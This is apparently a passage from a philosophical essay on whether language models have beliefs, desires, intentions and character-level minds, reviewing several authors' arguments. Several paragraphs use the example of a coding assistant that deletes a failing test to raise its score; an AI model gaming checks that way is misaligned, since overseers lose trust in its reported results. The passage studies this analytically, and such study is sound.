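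The example supports Friedman and Duede's claim that studies of internal states should start from behavior, but researchers also had to investigate how the fish processed the signals. Behavior alone is also not enough to distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose a prompt says that a bridge can carry 10 tonnes, and a model plans gravel deliveries accordingly. When it learns that school buses use the bridge too, it recommends an inspection. It may have only accepted the figure, or it may have believed it with 95% confidence all along and treated a 5% risk as tolerable for gravel but not for children. To find out, we need a measure of its confidence other than the recommendation. We could ask it for odds in a separate conversation, or check whether an internal state that tracks its confidence changed when the buses came up.

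### What a goal would need

We can build a twin for a goal in the same way. The assistant that deletes a failing test might be marking the deletion as what an assistant in a transcript like this one would do next, rather than wanting a high score. Changing what the model believes about the scoring would test simple versions of this twin, as it did for the habit explanation.

Friedman and Duede cite a condition that Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini use for desires. Roughly, a system that desires something is disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. This condition is close to Bennett's starting point, so his problem of separating desires from beliefs applies to it too.

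Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use a longer list of conditions for desire, which includes being pleased when the desired thing seems to have happened, believing that it is good, and noticing information that bears on it. A system has to meet enough of these conditions, but not all of them. The fitted preferences that predicted models' choices but not how well the models worked seem to meet few of them. We can't use the list to decide borderline cases unless somebody says how many conditions are enough.

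Friedman and Duede also discuss whether language models have intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find internal states that represent a possible last word well before the model reaches it. The philosopher Williams found that such states have some properties of intentions, including abstract content and an influence on what comes later. But a model that has settled on "hat" may still be influenced by "cat", and Williams thought this conflicted with the commitment that an intention involves. Friedman and Duede reply that people who have settled on a plan often keep another in reserve and let it affect how they carry out the first.

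Gradually strengthening the "cat" state could help distinguish a committed plan from two words that are just competing influences. A committed planner resists reconsidering, so strengthening the state should have almost no effect until the change is large. If the words are just competing influences, each small increase should make "cat" a little more likely.

### Arguments that debunk machine minds

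Many people reject all such attributions on more general grounds. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, respond to two common arguments.

The *robustness strategy* is to argue from failures. If a model had some ability, it should succeed on every task for which that ability is sufficient, but models fail some of these tasks. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" partly because they may receive the word as a few chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, without noticing that it was Noah's Ark.

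These are good replies to a single failure. For a long series of failures, a separate excuse for each is not enough, because the excuses would be as piecemeal as the behavior rules that Tomasello and Call complained about. But each excuse can be tested. If the chunks cause the failures, the model should do better when the letters are separated by spaces, and its mistakes should be concentrated in spelling tasks.

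The *etiological strategy* appeals to how a model came to be the way it is, or to how it works. A typical claim is that the model is only predicting the next word, so we needn't suppose that it believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues say that this argument works only if the explanation in terms of next-word prediction competes with the one in terms of beliefs, and is better. We don't usually think that an explanation in terms of neurons rules out one in terms of beliefs. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* makes a similar point using David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the hardware that carries it out. A correct description at one level doesn't rule out a correct description at another.

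Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a simpler explanation is better only when other things are equal. A model's training to predict words can explain any output after the fact, but we can't use it to predict which outputs the model will produce. If we attribute a theory of mind to the model, we can predict that it will succeed on other tests.

Grzankowski and colleagues are right that "it just predicts the next word" is a poor argument against belief. But the twin avoids both of their replies, because it is a competing account of what the same state represents and it predicts that the state will change with the kind of text. They come close to this point when they note that the prediction of fragile performance comes from the hypothesis of superficial pattern matching, not from facts about training. So they have answered the vague versions of the debunking argument, but skeptics can still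 propose a specific alternative.

Grzankowski and colleagues start by presuming that something that appears to have a mind has one unless we find a reason to doubt it. They cite Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen pal. We would be sure that the pen pal had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to change our view on learning that it was a machine.

But it might not be arbitrary if we also learned that the machine had been trained on an enormous number of other people's letters, for the same reason that a child's success on a false-belief test is better evidence than a model's. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning for reports of conscious experience. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* applies it to whatever models say about their own mental states, since training on human text would produce such statements whether or not they were true. It mentions a version of Claude that ran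 a vending machine business and said it would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. So a variable that controls only what a model says about its beliefs is weak evidence that it has them.

The positive proposal in *Deflating Deflationism* is more useful than the presumption. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that a model could have a lean kind of belief, which they call *F-belief* after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An F-belief is an internal state that has a certain content and plays the causal role of a belief. Human beliefs may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion, but F-beliefs would still be genuine mental states.

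Some mental concepts, such as mental imagery, are partly about the mechanism. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet they can do tasks that most people solve by picturing objects. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls such concepts "deep", and suggests that belief and desire are relatively "shallow". If so, an intervening variable with the right content and effects could be a belief even in a system very unlike a brain. But a state that means "this text would say that cakes bake at 450°F" has the wrong content to be an F-belief about cakes.

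### The model or the character

When a user asks a language model to play a medieval monk, it may say that the sun goes around the earth. The non-mental twin of the model's belief, a variable that tracks what a text of this kind would assert, predicts this correctly. But that variable might be a real belief of the monk's.

Keeling and Street argue that characters like this can have minds. They begin with two people playing Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and Callum plays a long-winded bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire to keep order at court. But we can predict the game at least as well by assuming two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, as by assuming four, because the players have beliefs about how their characters behave and want to keep the game going. Assuming two minds also accounts for moments when someone breaks character to argue about the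 rules. So interpretationists have good reason to deny that the queen has a mind of her own.

Keeling and Street think a conversation with a language model is different. They consider three explanations:

| What has a mind | Number of minds | Keeling and Street's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user, who imagines the character's | 1 | Can't explain why attributing beliefs to the character predicts its replies |
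| The user and the model, which plays the character as Roberta plays the queen | 2 | The model has no coherent psychology apart from its characters |
| The user and the character | 2 | The best explanation |

They argue against the first by contrasting the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people on the island would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks, because the ball never does anything that could show either of them to be wrong, whereas a character's replies can.

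This is a good argument against treating the character as a product of the user's imagination. But the number of minds doesn't help us choose between the other two explanations, because both involve two minds. To choose between them, Keeling and Street have to rely on the claim that the model has no psychology of its own, and they give two reasons for it.

The weaker one is that several copies of a model, or different models, may produce successive replies in one conversation. Jonathan Birch used this fact to argue that a lasting character is an illusion. Keeling and Street answer that a character can continue from one copy to another if the copies have similar enough dispositions. If that is right, a mind belonging to the model could continue in the same way, so they can't use the same fact against such a mind.

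Their better reason comes from work by Sam Marks and colleagues. Assistant training does little to change how models behave outside conversations between a user and an assistant. This suggests that the assistant's goals belong to the character. It is weaker evidence that the assistant's beliefs do, because a network presumably draws on the same facts when it fills in a table of capital cities as when it answers a user's question.

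Anyone who denies minds to both the model and the character must also explain why we can predict what the character will do. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that role-play normally requires an actor. We can predict a character in a play because a real person has thought about how the character would behave. One explanation that doesn't require an actor is that the model stitches together fragments of human writing, as in the surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only part of it. That might explain the shifting voices of early models, but it doesn't explain well how an assistant keeps a stable personality while it searches the web and uses tools.

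Counting links can help decide whether a variable is a state of the model or of a character it plays. Suppose a model can play ten characters, all of whom know the same 100 facts. If each character has its own copy of every fact, there are 1,000 states. If they all draw on one store, there are 100 facts and ten links to the store, plus exceptions such as the monk's astronomy. Researchers could test for a shared store by changing one fact while the model plays one character, then checking whether the other characters' answers change too. If they do, it makes more sense to attribute the knowledge to the model and only the exceptions to the characters.

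The same test works for goals. Researchers could give the coding assistant the same failing test while it plays a careful auditor, a hurried intern and its usual self. If it acts to raise its score in every role, and the same internal state is responsible each time, the goal belongs to the model. If the state appears only with the usual assistant, the goal belongs to that character, assuming characters can have goals. Keeling and Street argue that they can, but their argument depends on interpretationism, which they don't try to defend. They also exclude some characters. A model told only "You are a pirate" may just repeat pirate clichés, and then researchers can predict its replies as well from the instruction as from any belief or desire.
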